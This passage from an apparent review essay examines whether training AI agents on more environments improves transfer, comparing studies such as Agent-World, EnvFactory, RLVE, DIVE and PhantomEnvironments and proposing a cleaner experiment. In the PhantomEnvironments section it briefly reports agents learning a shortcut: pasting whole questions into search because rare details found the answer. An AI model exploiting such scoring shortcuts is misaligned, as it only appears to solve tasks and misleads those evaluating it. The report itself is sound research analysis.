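The largest published experiment of this kind is in *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance. The researchers had AI agents collect data from the web, organise it into databases and write tools to read and change them. They kept 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. They trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested the models in four outside domains: a database, web search, requests that need several rounds of tool use, and customer service for an airline.

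The average score across four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as environments were added. It jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then rose more slowly. Web search improved from 7.0% to 47.0%, which accounts for about half of the rise in the average. The database score rose from 4.8% to 19.9%.

The figure for zero environments matches the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before any training with Agent-World. The full Agent-World recipe first trains that model to imitate 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger ByteDance model, then applies reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. Much of the difference between zero and 1,978 environments may therefore come from imitating the stronger model. The increase from 10 environments upwards is more informative, but Dong and colleagues do not say in their main text whether every run used the same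 number of tasks.

After the main training on nearly two thousand environments, the researchers also had another AI agent examine the trained agent's failures, then generated new tasks for the environments where the trained agent was weakest. Two rounds of this raised the database score of a 14-billion-parameter agent from 29.5% to 38.1%, so extra practice in existing environments can still help an agent that has already trained on many.

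### Good results from 85 environments

In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in only 85 environments, using 1,622 conversations for imitation and 953 for reinforcement learning. They compared these agents with published models trained in more environments, 191 for *EnvScaler* (2026) and 526 for a method called AWM. All the agents started from the same Qwen3 models. The scores are averages over four sets of tests in which agents use software tools.

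| Environments | Training tasks | Tasks per environment | Score, 4 billion parameters | Score, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24.09 | 29.23 |
| 526 | 3,315 | 6 | 25.47 | 28.65 |
| 191 | 11,572 | 61 | 29.56 | 32.72 |
| 85 | 2,575 | 30 | 30.77 | 33.40 |

The larger model trained on 526 environments scored slightly below the untrained one. One possible reason is that six tasks per environment are too few to learn anything well. However, the methods also differed in how they made tasks and graded results, so the table shows only that the number of environments is a poor guide to quality. EnvFactory's lead over EnvScaler is also small, at 1.21 points for one model size and 0.68 for the other.

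Xu and colleagues also trained agents on random subsets of 50 and 75 of their own environments. Performance on a test of multi-step tool use rose with each increase, and they call the smaller gain from 75 to 85 a diminishing return. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain would be expected even if every environment were equally useful. They don't report whether agents with fewer environments also had fewer conversations to learn from.

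### Holding the amount of data fixed

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, a study at Meta, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of using more types of problem while keeping the total number fixed. They trained one Qwen3-8B model on 20,000 problems that asked it to write a program from a description and examples. They trained another on 5,000 problems of this type and 5,000 from each of three others: finding an input that produces a given output, predicting a program's output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test.

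The model trained on four kinds of problem did significantly better than the other model on two outside mathematics tests. On programming tests, it was slightly less likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but more likely to solve it within ten. Unlike the other model, it did not overfit to easy programming problems and get worse at medium ones.

In a further experiment, a Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over the four environments did better on the mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. This comparison is less controlled, because the two sets also differed in who wrote the problems and how hard they were. Sancaktar and colleagues also increased the real set from 25,000 to 81,000 problems for Qwen3-8B, but performance still levelled off early.

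Variety may be only part of the reason for the improvement in mathematics. Three of the four kinds of problem, like mathematics tests, require a particular value as the answer instead of a program. Training a model only on 20,000 output-prediction problems would show how much of the gain comes from this similarity.

Each environment in *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) is a program that generates problems of one kind, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku, and checks the answers. The researchers trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with otherwise identical settings, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. Every model did better on these unseen kinds of problem when trained on more environments. Even a single environment can keep generating fresh problems, so the models trained on fewer environments were not short of data.

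Zeng and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence that variety has a benefit of its own, but it covers only environments where the model reads a problem and writes one answer, with no further interaction. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, sorting and Sudoku could count as different kinds of task under the same rules. Zeng and colleagues also used only one fixed collection of environments at each size, so the result for a single environment depends on which one they chose.

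Their method also adjusts the difficulty of each environment to the model. Models trained on the same 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty did worse. As in XLand, the choice of tasks mattered as well as the number of environments.

In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of varying an agent's tools. They trained some models to imitate 12,000 examples from one to four specialist fields (finance, medicine, biology and academic research). Others imitated 12,000 to 48,000 examples of web research, all using the same two tools. Across the outside tests, 12,000 varied examples gave better results than 48,000 web-research examples. At the largest training sets, adding more web-research examples made the models worse on most of these tests.

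Some of those tests used financial or medical tools, which resemble the varied training set more than the web-research set, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. Another of their experiments isolates it better. Two sets of models started with financial tools, and their training sets grew from 12,000 to 48,000 examples. One set saw more combinations of the same tools, while the other also gained tools from new fields. Adding tools from new fields produced larger and longer-lasting gains than adding only new combinations, which helped a little and soon stopped helping.

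### Training in one invented world

In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) got broad transfer from a single environment. They used a program to generate a fictional world of people with families, friends and hobbies, and wrote an article about each person from templates. The agent had to answer questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?", with up to seven such links. It received only the question and had to find the articles with a search tool. The program also generated the answers, so adding questions took almost no extra work.

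Agents trained on about 55,000 questions did as well in a new fictional world as in the one they were trained in, at every level of difficulty. In a world ten times larger, they did only slightly worse. They also improved on real search tests. For example, the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, a standard set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

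Kabra and colleagues compared this with training on the same number of real questions, whose answers came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. On three tests that used the same copy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.7 after training on the real questions and 52.2 after training on the invented world. On three newer tests, the model trained on the invented world scored higher. A likely reason is that an agent can sometimes answer a real question from memory, so training on real questions does less to teach it to search.

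A pair of tests with equivalent questions about real and invented things supports this explanation. The small Qwen model originally scored 8 points higher on the real version. Training on real questions widened the gap to 11 points, while training in the invented world closed it. For a Phi model from Microsoft, however, the gap grew from 7.0 to 8.4 points after training in the invented world.

Invented facts also did not prevent every shortcut. In a variant of the world, half the questions contained two or three extra details, such as a friend whose hobby was reading. Rare details led the search tool straight to the right article, so agents learned to paste in the whole question. They stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real tests. Xi and colleagues' untrained agent had the same habit of pasting in the full text in WebShop.

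These results suggest that one environment can be enough if the agent cannot memorise its content and the test keeps the same rules. The agents always used a search tool to find documents and then gave an answer. The new worlds changed the facts, and the real tests also changed the style and subject of the documents, but neither required unfamiliar actions. Zeng and colleagues' single environment also produced endless new problems, but models trained on it did worse on unseen kinds of problem than models trained on 256 environments.

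### How closely the tests resembled the training

Agent-World's results on a wider set of tests suggest that its agents improved most on tests that resembled their training. The training environments consisted mostly of databases and data files. MCP-Mark, the source of the database test, has five parts, each based on a different kind of software. The 8-billion-parameter agent scored 14.3 points higher than the original model on databases and 10.0 points higher on files. It gained 4.4 points on the code-sharing site GitHub, 3.6 on the note-taking program Notion, and nothing on controlling a web browser. The curve relating scores to the number of environments includes only the database part of MCP-Mark, so it may overstate the benefit for unfamiliar software.

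However, the same curve includes only the airline part of the customer-service test, where the agent gained less than in retail or telecoms, so the researchers did not simply pick their best results.

EnvFactory's 85 environments covered fields such as finance, travel and office work but not telecoms. Its training lowered the score on the telecoms part at all three model sizes, from 21.9 to 13.2 for the largest. Agent-World's training raised the score of a model of that size from 18.0 to 50.9. Agent-World had 23 times as many environments, but also about 17 times as many training examples, so it is unclear which made the difference.

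The number of test environments matters too. According to EnvScaler's count, one common test of multi-step tool use, which Xu and colleagues used for their subsets, has 800 tasks but only eight environments. An earlier version of the customer-service test has two. With $E$ test environments and $m$ tasks in each, the standard error of an average improvement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_E^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{Em}},$$

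where $\sigma_E$ is how much the true improvement varies between environments and $\sigma_T$ how much results vary between tasks within one. More tasks reduce only the second term. If the improvement varies between environments by 10 points, the first term alone gives an error of 3.5 points with eight environments and 7.1 with two, however many tasks they contain. With the 50 environments in Zeng and colleagues' test, it gives 1.4. A difference of a point or two between methods on a handful of environments therefore says little about how they would compare on others.

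### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A clearer experiment would vary the number of environments and the number of tasks independently. Researchers could divide 10,000 tasks evenly among 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, and train agents on each set. Repeating this with 1,000 and 100,000 tasks would show whether extra tasks can make up for a lack of environments. All the agents would need the same starting model, number of training steps and range of difficulty, and none should learn from a stronger model's examples. The researchers should also draw each collection of environments several times, so that the result does not depend on one lucky choice.

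Researchers could test whether memorisation is the problem by running every combination twice, once with fixed names and facts and once with new ones in every attempt. If new names and facts made one environment nearly as useful as a hundred, laboratories could save a great deal of money by randomising the content of their existing environments. Any large remaining gap would have to come from the rules or the kinds of task.

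The tests would need three levels: new content under familiar rules, new rules with familiar actions, and environments with new actions and observations. Ideally a different team would build the tests, since environments from one team tend to share a format. The experiment could use models far larger than those in most of these studies. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes training a 357-billion-parameter model on 1,000 tasks in one detailed environment and testing it on 150 held-out tasks and a set of outside benchmarks. Training the same model on 1,000 tasks from 100 simpler environments would provide the missing comparison.
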